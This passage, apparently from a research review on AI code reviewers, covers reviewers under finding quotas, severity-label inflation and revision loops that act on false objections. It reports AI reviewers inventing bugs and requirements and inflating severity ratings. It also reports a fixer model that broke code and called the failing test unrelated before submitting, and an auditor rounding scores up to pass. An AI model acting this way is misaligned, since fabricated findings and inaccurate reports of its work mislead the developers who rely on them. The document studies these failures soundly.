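Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 mistaken rejections by their main reason. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that was not in the description. In 13.2%, it claimed a boundary error, such as a loop that stops one item too early, and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about speed, style and numerical precision were rare.

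In Jin and Chen's experiment, the models invented most of their objections, whereas Barali and Paudel's extraction results had suggested that padding would consist mostly of inflated findings. The difference may come from the kinds of objection each request allowed. Jin and Chen asked whether the code met its requirement and, in the longest prompt, told the models to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, so a complaint about style could hardly justify answering no. A quota usually asks for "issues", which covers nearly anything, so a reviewer that needs a third one can report something trivial.

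If that is right, restricting a quota to functional bugs would replace the nitpicks used as padding with false claims about bugs, which take longer to dismiss. A programmer can reject an objection to a variable name at a glance, but has to work through the algorithm to reject a vague claim that it skips a step. No one has tested this prediction.

Rejections of buggy code were not always well founded either. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanations matched the symptom in 98.2% of cases but the type of bug in only 59.1%. Some mismatches were mild, as with a digit-counting function that stops when the number reaches 12 instead of zero. The model pointed to the faulty condition but described it as missing logic, while the reference label was a wrong value. Still, a reviewer can correctly reject a program without correctly identifying its bug, so recall based on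 verdicts alone can overstate how many real defects the reviewer reports.

### Pressure to find more bugs

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, as reviewers of real code changes. One reviewer listed problems in a single pass. Another went back over its first review in a loop, with instructions to find missed bugs and refine its comments. The paper reports that the looping reviewer made more comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant, while the single-pass reviewer missed some bugs.

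This resembles a quota in that the instruction implies the first review was incomplete. But the looping reviewer also had more chances to comment, so the repetition could have caused the extra noise. Every change in the set contained a known bug, so Pereira and colleagues had no correct work on which to measure false alarms.

*We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall*, from Kodus, which develops a commercial code reviewer, reports a similar trade-off. When Kodus ran the bug-finding part of its system several times and merged the results, the number of known bugs found rose from 72 to 84 out of 136, and the number of false positives rose from 170 to 328. Each extra bug came with about 13 extra false positives, though some of those may have been real bugs missing from the list of 136.

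Several runs of an ordinary review raised the system's recall from 53% to only 62% and added considerable noise. If the system missed bugs at random, a single extra run would have raised recall to 78%.

The developers at Kodus also tried asking the model to reconsider areas it might have missed. Most such changes to the prompt had no effect beyond the normal variation between runs. Often the model had read the faulty line but failed to recognize the fault. In one case, a program had a security hole because it passed an address supplied by a user to a Ruby function that can open web pages. The model traced the address to the right line but didn't recognize that the function could make network requests. Demanding more findings would not have given it that knowledge and might have led it to report a false one.

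### Reviewers that were free to pass the work

Recent models can have a much lower false alarm rate. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework. Coding agents had written the changes to resolve reported issues, and every change passed a standard benchmark's tests. Using stricter tests and their own checks, the researchers classified 35 changes as correct and 55 as wrong.

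The reviewers were told to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Remarks about style, security or speed went in a separate field and were not grounds for failure. The reviewers could read the whole project's code and write and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

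| Model and effort | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Acceptances that described the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 2 | 37 | 11 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 2 | 26 | 12 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 2 | 25 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 2 | 36 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 3 | 33 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 3 | 27 | 12 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 2 | 43 | 12 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 7 | 35 | 13 |
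| Haiku 5.5, high | 4 | 28 | 16 |

The reviewers rejected a correct change in 27 of 315 reviews, or 8.6%. In 24 of these, the main claim was a real defect. The official fix had the same defect in 18 cases, the defect was outside the reported issue in five, and it was within the issue in one. One other review relied on a defect that does not occur, and the claims in the remaining two could not be verified because there was too little material. At most three of the 315 reviews therefore rejected a correct change mainly because of an invented finding.

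The true rate on other code could be higher. The 315 reviews cover only 35 changes, all from one project. Claude models sorted the objections, and no person checked the sorting. The models did not sort the remarks in reviews that passed correct changes, and those remarks may have included other false objections. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after collecting the data and changed 11 of them. With the original labels, the reviewers rejected correct changes in 37 of 270 reviews, or 13.7%. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that uses this kind of review.

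Opus also seems to have memorized many of the official fixes during training. In a separate test, it saw only the issue descriptions, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced every line of the fix that the description did not contain. Memorization could make it more likely to approve a change that resembles the official fix, so false alarms might be more common on private code. However, they were also rare in the reviews that showed no sign of memorization.

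The same reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes in every setting, a result that people who favor quotas could reasonably cite. But in 111 of the 290 mistaken acceptances, the reviewer had described the defect in its comments and accepted the change anyway. Rajasekaran observed the same behavior in Anthropic's evaluator, and a quota alone would probably not fix it.

Some of these acceptances may also have been right. A Claude model compared the stricter tests with the issue descriptions and judged that the issue clearly required the tested behavior for only 6 of the 55 wrong changes. Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those six. With so few clear cases, it is hard to say how careless the reviewers were.

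Some approvals were plainly careless, however. At low effort, Opus answered without reasoning first in 18 of its 90 reviews and approved the change every time, though six of those 18 changes were wrong. Sonnet skipped reasoning in nine reviews at low or medium effort and also approved every change. Such approvals make a reviewer look better on correct work than it deserves, but they don't explain the low false alarm rate. At high effort, all three models reasoned in every review and still rejected correct changes in only 9 of 105 reviews.

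Raising the effort setting is another way to make a reviewer check more thoroughly without requiring a set number of issues. When effort went from low to medium, Opus caught 11 more wrong changes without rejecting any more correct ones, and each review cost about five cents more. With the same increase, Haiku caught eight more wrong changes but also rejected five more correct ones.

### What a quota would have required

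GPT-4o's false alarm rate was 73% with Jin and Chen's longest prompt, while Opus 5.5's was 6% in Shen and colleagues' Django study. Both sets of reviewers were allowed to pass the work, so that permission cannot explain the difference. Shen and colleagues used newer models, let them run code, gave them narrow grounds for failing a change, and used a different kind of task. Any of these could have lowered the rate, and comparing the two studies cannot separate their effects. The ability to run code may have mattered a great deal, since 216 of the 232 rejections in the Django study, counting those of wrong changes, included a concrete test case or a command with its result.

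The low rate also doesn't show that newer models would resist a quota. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, several recent Claude models rarely faulted sound arguments until they received a note about the user's past frustration.

In the Django study, reviewers found no reason to fail the correct changes in 288 of 315 reviews. If a quota had required at least one defect serious enough to fail the change, all 288 reviews would have needed an objection that the reviewer had not thought worth making. Some reviewers might have promoted a minor remark, others invented a bug, and others refused to comply. Shen and colleagues' data are not enough to tell how many would have done each.

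Even when the reviewers rejected a change, they reported only about 1.3 findings on average (293 findings across 232 rejections), so a minimum of three, like the one in BMAD's old workflow, would have been hard to meet. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, because BMAD's reviewers could also count minor issues.

It is also unknown whether a quota would have caught more of the wrong changes. In 115 of the 290 mistaken acceptances, the reviewer described no part of the defect, and a quota might have made it look again. The 810 reviews cost about $33 in model fees, so researchers could cheaply repeat them with a quota and count both the additional defects found and the false objections.

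## Why severity labels drift upward

A reviewer that has to report a serious defect in sound work can invent a bug or label a minor remark as serious. Relabeling is easier because the remark already points to something real. It can do as much harm as inventing a bug, since many decisions depend on the label alone. A team might keep a change out of the shared code whenever its review contains a high-severity finding, fix medium-severity findings within the week, and leave low-severity ones unfixed.

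Labels also affect what readers see first and how researchers score reviewers. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security reviewer that lists the most severe issues first, and the model may set the severity itself. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compares models as code reviewers, and one of its scores counts a critical finding four times as much as a medium one, a high finding twice as much, and a low finding half as much. Relabeling a finding from low to high quadruples its weight in that score.

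### How a quota could raise the labels

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a quota on severity labels, so for now the idea that quotas inflate them is based on reasoning about how reviews work.

One reason to expect severity labels to inflate is that a reviewer has to make its padding look worth reporting. A reviewer that needs a third finding could write that a variable name is unclear, but this sounds like an excuse for a finding. If it adds that the name might lead a future programmer to introduce a bug, the finding seems to deserve a medium label.

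Severity labels drift upward more easily because a reviewer usually assigns the label while writing the finding, before anyone has run the code or checked which other parts of the program use it. At that point, the main evidence of the problem's consequences is the reviewer's own description of them.

A gate that reacts only to high-severity findings also pushes labels upward. If the code is good and the reviewer labels its findings accurately, the gate never blocks anything, and the developer in charge of the prompt may conclude that the reviewer is too lenient and reword the prompt until the gate blocks something. A quota that counts only serious findings pushes labels upward more directly, because the easiest way to meet it is to promote a low-severity finding.

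### Security reports that models rated too high

The most detailed evidence on how models assign severity comes from bug bounties, programs in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Many companies rate these flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidential data is exposed, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

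Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr to eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several small open-weight ones. For each report, the company and the person who reported the flaw had already agreed on the answers to all eight questions. The researchers varied the prompt by adding an example report, step-by-step instructions, or both, which made 30 combinations of model and prompt.

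The best combinations chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination rated at least 45.4% of the reports too high, and the worst rated 91.0% too high. But one combination also rated 47.9% too low, so it must have erred about equally in both directions.

The models did worst on minor flaws. The set had 25 low-severity reports, and when the prompt included an example, no model correctly labeled more than one of them. No model gave the low label to more than ten reports in total. The set had 77 high-severity reports, but the models labeled between 75 and 123 reports as high, and seven of the eight models exceeded the correct number.

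The excess of reports labeled high is weaker evidence of inflation than it appears, because some may be critical reports that were rated too low. Qwen2.5-7B labeled only 2 reports critical when 43 should have been. The errors on low reports are also partly a result of the scale, since almost any mistake on a low report raises its rating. The direction of the scores is better evidence of inflation, as is a comparison with a simple program that predicted severity from word frequencies. That program, trained on other bounty reports, put most of the 240 reports in the medium class rather than the high one.

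Most of the eight models are old by late-2026 standards. Feng and colleagues argue that better models would not remove the problem, because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, did no better than GPT-4o. That comparison is weak evidence about current models, which they tried on only four reports.

### Why "low" is harder to justify than "high"

Feng and colleagues attribute the missing low labels to the evidence each score requires. An assessor can justify a high score with one plausible way for an attacker to do serious damage. A low score implies that no worse outcome is possible, and a report rarely contains enough information to establish that. An uncertain model will therefore tend to choose a higher score, even if it does not generally exaggerate.

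Researchers looked closely at four reports and found three kinds of mistake, all of which raised the score. In one kind, models treated possible damage as if it had happened. For example, one report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and, for instance, install a program for controlling the server. The flaw itself revealed no data, but every model that gave a usable rating put the loss of confidentiality at the maximum.

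Models also confused the size of the damage with scope, which is whether an attack crosses from one security authority into another. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the computer's system files. The damage is severe, but Word and those files are under the same authority, so the scope is unchanged. All eight models labeled it as changed. A newer model labeled it correctly, though it may have memorized the example.

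When a report left out information, the models' responses often noted the gap and then assigned a higher severity, and GPT-4o's output explicitly described this as being conservative. This fits the argument about low scores well, but nobody has counted how often each mistake occurred across the 240 reports.

The difficulty also appeared in a small experiment with current models, which used three of these reports and a new one. The new report described an application that let users change the email address on an account without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could use the new address to reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. The reporter had not claimed that a takeover was possible. The researchers then had a model rewrite the report on a form that separated the reporter's claims from what the test had shown, and Opus scored it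 4.2. Both scores are medium, so a gate that used only the label would have treated them the same way. With an earlier version of the form, which stated that no takeover was claimed, the score fell to 2.4, or low.

It is unclear which of these scores was right. Huntr had published a score of 8.1 for the same flaw, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database had published 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports in this test. So some of what the study counts as inflation may be reasonable disagreement about how far to follow a chain of consequences.

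People who report flaws for money have a reason to stress what could go wrong, because bounties typically grow with severity. A reviewer under a quota is in a similar position, but it also grades the severity of the problems it describes. If descriptions of possible harm raise a model's ratings, then describing a trivial finding in alarming terms to make it sound worthwhile could lead the reviewer to label it as more severe. This is a guess based on a related task, but it would be easy to test.

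### How AI peer reviewers grade their concerns

Scientific peer review allows a rough comparison between AI and human reviewers. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Ming Jin (2026) compared AI reviews of 48 machine-learning papers, half of them accepted, with the official reviews from three conferences. Jin called an official concern decisive if the area chair, who weighs the reviews and the authors' replies, treated it as a reason to reject the paper. By this definition, no official concern about an accepted paper was decisive.

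In five of the six setups, the AI systems treated between 25% and 55% of their own concerns about the same papers as decisive. For one system running on Claude Opus, the share was 49% on accepted papers and 52% on rejected ones, so its severity labels barely distinguished the two groups. An official reviewer had raised a moderate concern that one paper's main measure lacked formal validation, and the authors had resolved it. The AI system wrote that the measure did not approximate the quantity it was meant to capture, and treated this as fatal.

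A quota might cause the same kind of escalation, but here it happened without one. The comparison is too harsh on the AI systems, though. A paper can be accepted despite a serious flaw, and the official count is zero by definition. Most of the systems also gave no severity labels, so a model inferred them from the wording and layout of each review. The system with the 49% rate had a section headed "reasons for rejection", which probably made its concerns look decisive.

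The sixth setup, a group of cooperating agents running on GPT-4o, had a much lower rate of 10%. It labeled its own concerns as critical, major or minor, and its rate was lower partly because its lists included many minor concerns. Among its three most severe concerns per paper, the rate was 28%. A quota could hide inflation in the same way, because two trivial findings labeled low would reduce the share of high labels without making the label on the remaining finding more accurate.

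### Models that prefer the middle

Other experiments seem to contradict the idea of upward drift. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (Putra, Saputra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 known flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Human auditors had rated 30 of the flaws low, 80 medium and 34 high. Three of the strongest baseline models each rated 29 or 30 of the low flaws medium, and they also moved many of the high ones down to medium. Putra and colleagues call this "severity centrality bias" and suggest that an uncertain model picks medium because it is the safest answer.

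These three models had been trained on similar flaws, and their results look quite different from those of untrained models. Two of the eight untrained models labeled every flaw medium. For the other six, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that each labeled between 83 and 137 of the 144 flaws high. CodeGemma-7B, for example, was right only 34 times, and its figures match 137 answers of "high" and 7 of "medium". After training, it mostly chose medium. More than half of the flaws in the whole dataset were medium, so training may simply have taught it which answer was most often correct.

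Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, found less upward drift. They asked models for CVSS scores on pieces of vulnerable C and C++ code, each at most 300 characters long. CodeLlama2-7B clustered its answers at medium and rarely chose low or none. CodeLlama2-13B and GPT-4o-mini almost never chose critical, and GPT-4o-mini rated some critical flaws as medium or as no problem at all. Code that short often leaves out whatever makes a flaw dangerous. These models were also given much less text about possible harm than the models reading bounty reports, which may be why they were more cautious.

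A model can even be too generous to the author. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, built an automated auditor for research packages, which contain a project's claims, code and evidence. They planted errors in 23 packages and asked the auditor for findings and scores. In 17 packages, it rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. In 22, it correctly labeled as critical a claim that contradicted the project's record of a failed approach. The rubric required a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 in such cases, but the auditor gave 3 or 4.

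A reviewer can be severe about a single finding and lenient about the work as a whole. Liu, Pei and colleagues recommend that models produce only the findings and that a fixed rule compute the verdict from them. This would prevent the model from being lenient in the verdict, but every inflated severity label would then affect the verdict directly.

The evidence for upward drift is good at the bottom of the scale, where models seldom grade a security flaw as low when working from a written description. This held for both the bounty reports and the smart contracts, whether the models favored medium or high. The evidence that models push everything toward critical is much weaker, and several models avoid that label.

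When a review has a quota, the low end of the severity scale matters most, because most of the findings added as padding deserve a low label or none. If models rate those findings as they rate minor security flaws, a gate that blocks on medium or above would stop nearly every padded review. A gate that blocks only on high would do so for some models but not others. Models might rate findings differently in ordinary code review than in security work, where assuming the worst is often sensible.

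### When real problems become rare

People can also widen their idea of a problem as problems become less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants a series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purple dots blue. They also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

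This could matter for repeated reviews, where each round leaves fewer real defects. A person who had spent a week finding security holes might start to regard a missing comment as a defect and grade it as one. But rarity does not always have this effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that many earlier experiments, mostly on visual search, found that people become less willing to call something a target when targets are rare. Feedback helps determine which effect appears. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, volunteers who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call a lesion diseased when disease was rare. Without feedback, they shifted slightly the other way, but not by a statistically significant amount.

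There appears to be no published test of this effect in language models that review work. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* tests for it in a standard AI model, to assess such models as theories of human thinking, but that test differs greatly from a code review. The human explanation also fits many automated reviews poorly. Participants judged one item after another, while a reviewer that starts each round in a new conversation has no record that defects used to be common. The effect could still occur in a long conversation covering many files.

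### The same finding labeled by tone and by consequence

One remedy is to define each label by the problem's consequences, so that two people who disagree about severity are at least answering the same question. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to faulty test tasks. The auditor imagines giving only a task's instructions to five experienced developers and asks whether most of them could reliably write a solution that the tests would accept. If the instructions are clear, the severity is zero. If a competent developer could fill the gap with some work, it is minor, and if hardly anyone could tell what the task required, it is major.

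Defining severity is not enough if nobody checks what the bug actually does. Pereira and colleagues sensibly define severity as the extent of a bug's impact on the system, but they had a language model assign the labels from a description of the bug and its fix, so the labels could still depend on how serious the description sounded.

The same flaw can sound much worse depending on how a reviewer describes it. For example, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit function accepts temperatures below absolute zero (−273.15 °C). A reviewer could write that "missing validation allows impossible values to corrupt later calculations" and label the issue high, or write that the function has no lower limit and label it low.

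To label the finding by its consequence, the team first agrees on what the labels mean. High could mean that users get wrong results or lose data in ordinary use. Medium could mean that this happens only in unusual circumstances, and low that no input the program can receive would cause either. The reviewer then runs the function with −300 and gets −508, which confirms that it accepts an impossible temperature. Next, the reviewer searches for every call to the function. Suppose the only one is in a weather page that displays sensor readings, and the sensor's software discards anything below −90. Then no impossible temperature can reach the function, so the finding is low and the merge can go ahead.

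If the program also had a form for entering temperatures, a user could enter −300 and get −508. The finding would then be medium severity, even if the reviewer described it in the same words.

Feng and colleagues found that most reports lacked evidence that nothing worse could happen. A search for callers provides that evidence. This search takes little work in a small program, but the author of a public library can't know everyone who will use it, so the reviewer should mark the consequence as unknown instead of assuming the worst. This leaves more unknowns for someone to settle. When Feng and colleagues put the four test reports on the new form, the number of answers that Claude Haiku 5.5 marked as undetermined rose from 10 to 26.

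Checking consequences too literally can also make a label too low. The report about overwriting files, one of the four, had a demonstration that only created a new file. Working from the form, Haiku rated the harm of creating that file and scored the flaw 4.0, the lowest score in the medium range. A reviewer should therefore base the label on what a flaw makes possible in the program at hand, which can be more than a single test shows.

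## What happens when an agent acts on false objections

In many automated workflows, no person reads a finding before an agent acts on it by changing the code and requesting another review. Suppose a reviewer again reports that the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit function drops the fraction. The author model, the agent responsible for the code, accepts this and wraps the input in Python's float(), which converts it to a decimal number.

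This change makes no difference for ordinary numbers. But float() also accepts some text, including "nan", short for "not a number". The old function stopped with an error if it received that text, while the new one returns "not a number" as a temperature. The next reviewer can truthfully report this as a defect. Anyone reading the log would see a reviewer that keeps finding bugs, although the first finding was false and acting on it caused the real bug.

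### Where the loop can stop

The loop ends when the reviewer returns an empty report, the author model rejects the findings, the loop reaches its round limit, or a person steps in. A quota removes the first ending, which is the only one where the reviewer's output indicates that the work is finished.

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a system, different from BMAD's reviewer of the same name, in which one agent reviews code and another challenges the review. The system accepts the code only if the two agents immediately agree that it has no flaws. Otherwise the main agent edits the code and the review starts again. The system solved 87% of 105 programming puzzles, compared with 77% for a single attempt. If the reviewer had a quota, the two agents could never agree that the code had no flaws. Qiu and Gill's five-round limit applies to the discussion within each review, so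 it would not stop the edits.

Other designs would stop even if the reviewer had to meet a quota. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), agents translate physics proofs into the language of the proof checker Lean. A repair agent works through the reviewer's comments on a proposed change, but its revision does not trigger a new review, because that "would risk an unending review loop". The process ends when no comments remain open or after five iterations. Objections added to fill a quota could still affect the work, but only those from one list of comments.

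Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users set a script that blocks the agent from finishing until a check passes. According to Anthropic, the software overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. If the script called a reviewer with a quota of three issues per review, an agent with sound code would receive 24 findings before it could stop.

### Whether the author model refuses

An author model that recognized false findings could ignore them, but models are not very good at this. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) contains 1,199 expert-checked review comments, 435 of them untrustworthy. On the test portion, GLM-5.3 judged 70.5% of comments correctly, and a model trained for the task judged 76.6%. Labeling every comment trustworthy would be correct for about 64% of them if the test portion has the same mix as the whole set.

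Adding more agents doesn't reliably help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against findings, unanimously endorsed a claimed security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test refuted the claim. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, the second agent agreed with all of the reviewer's tentative concerns and added a speculative one of its own. A judging model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

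Models have also given up correct answers when asked to criticize their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, then told them to "find problems with your answer" and improve it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school math problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

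| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

In one math problem, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that Terry spends $75 in 30 days on two yogurts a day, at four for $5. When told to find problems in its answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake and replaced $75 with a wrong answer.

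The wording was not the only cause. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a neutral prompt that said its answer might be right or wrong, and its math score still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. The GPT-4 models answered only 200 questions per test, so small differences may be chance. The stopping point also mattered a great deal. When the researchers used the answer key to end the loop as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's score on everyday knowledge rose to 89.7% instead of falling. Some of that gain was probably luck, because a model that keeps retrying a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right option by chance.

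Newer models do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For the models as a group, a second look improved results on every benchmark. On logic problems with easily checked answers, at most 2.1% of answers went from right to wrong.

Results varied more on a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% of its first answers had been right, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. Gemini lost about 3.5% of its correct answers.

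In that test, the models could reply that they had found no errors, which a quota would forbid. Results from the word game Codenames suggest that a model may do worse if it acts as though it must revise. When Haiku could reconsider its clues, it changed them in about 99% of turns and its score fell, while the other four models' scores rose.

A hint of doubt can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", while the other models tested abandoned none. There appears to be no published experiment in which current models had to name a fixed number of faults in correct work and then revise it.

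### When another round does more harm than good

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a formula for the effect of another revision. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct now, *α* the probability that a revision repairs a wrong program, and *β* the probability that it breaks a correct one. The revision changes the share of correct programs by

(1 − *q*)*α* − *qβ*

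This is negative when *q* is greater than *α*/(*α* + *β*). A good fixer can therefore do harm on average if most of the code is already correct.

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, correct and wrong versions of 27 short Python functions, with five attempts at each. With an accurate test report, the model repaired the wrong version in 120 of 135 attempts and broke the correct version in 4 of 135. When the report on a correct version described failures from an earlier, wrong one, the model broke the code in 34 of 135 attempts. Like an invented finding, the outdated report describes a fault that the current code does not have.

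With accurate reports, another revision would do more harm than good only if more than 97% of the programs were already correct. If a reviewer described real faults in wrong programs but false ones in correct programs, and the model reacted as it did to the outdated reports, that threshold would fall to 78%. A batch that was 95% correct would be about 76% correct after one more round. If the rates stayed the same, the share would remain near 78% in further rounds, as each round broke some correct programs and repaired some wrong ones.

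These numbers are probably too pessimistic for current fixers. The model also broke 17 of 135 correct programs when given neutral text of the same length, so much of the harm may have come from the request to revise rather than from the report's content. An outdated test report may also be more convincing than an objection a reviewer made up, because it includes real inputs and expected results.

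In a longer experiment, Gao and colleagues made the smaller Qwen2.5-7B revise programs three times, whether or not the programs needed it. When the model saw detailed test reports, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. In 16% of the runs, the model produced a correct program but ended with an incorrect one. When the model saw only whether the program had passed, the percentage of correct programs stayed between 70% and 72%, so repetition alone does not explain the drop.

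Some losses came from how the loop parsed the model's replies. In the first experiment, the smaller model broke five correct programs despite accurate reports. Each time, it wrote "STATUS: DONE" without including any code, and the loop treated this as a failed change. The model could have returned the program unchanged, but the loop did not recognize "STATUS: DONE" alone as meaning that nothing needed fixing.

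### Imbue's experiment with a reviewer and a fixer

In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue tested a complete sequence of writing, review and repair on larger programs. It used 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems from real projects. An implementer wrote a change, a reviewer commented on it, and a fixer acted on the comments. None of them could see the others' conversations, and the fixer could not see the tests used for scoring. The reviewer was either Anthropic's Claude Code Review or Vet, an open-source tool. Imbue used different subsets of the tasks for its comparisons.

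Review and repair did not change the mean score by a statistically significant amount. In more than 70% of trials, the score did not change at all. Some scores improved. In one case, the implementer's code for a new feature in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, passed 22 of 23 tests. The reviewer found two issues, and all four versions of the fixer raised the score to 23.

Others got worse. In one case, Claude Opus had correctly repaired how the web browser qutebrowser reads colors, and the reviewer asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model acting as fixer, added them but also rewrote the code that rounds the numbers, which caused a test to fail. Sonnet said the failure was unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

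To see how often acting on a reviewer's findings broke correct work, Imbue ran the reviewer on 15 changes that already passed every test. The reviewer had findings on eight of them. Six were requests for tests, and two concerned possible errors in the code. After the fixer acted on the findings, one of the 15 changes no longer passed.

Imbue's reviewer had no quota and left seven of the 15 correct changes alone. Requiring at least one finding per change would have sent all 15 to the fixer, nearly doubling the number exposed to further editing. One failure is too little evidence to estimate how many more changes would have broken.

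The length of the comments also mattered. In one task, Opus had reorganized part of Ansible and passed 16 of 17 tests. When Sonnet received only a summary of the reviewer's three findings, it changed four lines and the code still passed 16 tests. When it also received the reviewer's detailed reasoning, it changed 113 lines in eight files and the code passed only 8. Imbue measured the size of the fixers' changes in 64 trials.

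| Fixer | Comments received | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

The original instruction told the fixer to fix the issues identified. Imbue tried several softer versions, such as one that told it to fix an issue only when confident the fix was correct. All of them reduced Sonnet's unnecessary changes and prevented its severe failures, while Opus behaved much as before. The exact wording mattered little as long as the fixer could skip an issue.

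### Bad repairs and bad findings

In most of Imbue's examples, the comment was reasonable but the fixer handled it badly. The request for color tests was sensible, and a careful fixer could have added them without changing the rounding. Using a stronger fixer, or letting the fixer skip difficult issues, reduces this kind of harm.

A false finding can do harm even when the fixer follows it perfectly. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which looks for security flaws in open-source software, reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the change proposed in one finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described. Only one of the 45 findings was wrong in this way, but even a more skilled fixer could have avoided the harm only by rejecting it.

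*MatSciBench* (2025) had models revise their own answers to materials science questions and measured how many of the resulting errors came from false findings. Across five models that did not use extended reasoning, revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had identified a problem that did not exist. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. This fits Gao and colleagues' formula, since the models had more correct answers to lose on the easy questions.

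Sometimes the code stays correct but becomes needlessly complicated. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound", because it was told to look for them. Acting on every finding leads to over-engineering. Anthropic's examples are extra layers of abstraction, defensive code, and tests for cases that cannot happen.

An agent acting on false objections to the weather page might wrap one line of temperature arithmetic in a TemperatureConverter class. It might add a check for a missing reading, even though the sensor's software always supplies one. It might also add a test that requires a particular error for −300 degrees, even though the software discards anything below −90. Later reviewers then have more code to comment on.

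Tests seldom detect over-engineering because they check a program's behavior, which is still correct. Imbue points out that its scores didn't change despite real improvements, such as a fix that stopped a program from repeating its setup every time someone asked for its version. The scores could miss over-engineering in the same way.

### The cost to people

Someone has to check the findings that an agent does not handle. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in industry, reports that manual inspection takes 10 to 20 minutes per warning. Those warnings came from conventional analysis tools, and many review comments are quicker to judge. But if false findings from a reviewer took as long to check, the 17 per extra defect in the earlier example would take roughly three to six hours, instead of the 85 minutes estimated at five minutes per finding.

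For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Among those who answered questions about AI review, 42% said that nitpicking comments appeared at least half the time, 35% said the same of inaccurate comments, and 28% said it of comments that were hard or slow to verify. People can also act on false findings. One developer described colleagues introducing problems by changing code to match comments that seemed plausible but made no sense.

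Still, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. However, developers who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of code to review than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest people were more likely to adopt it.

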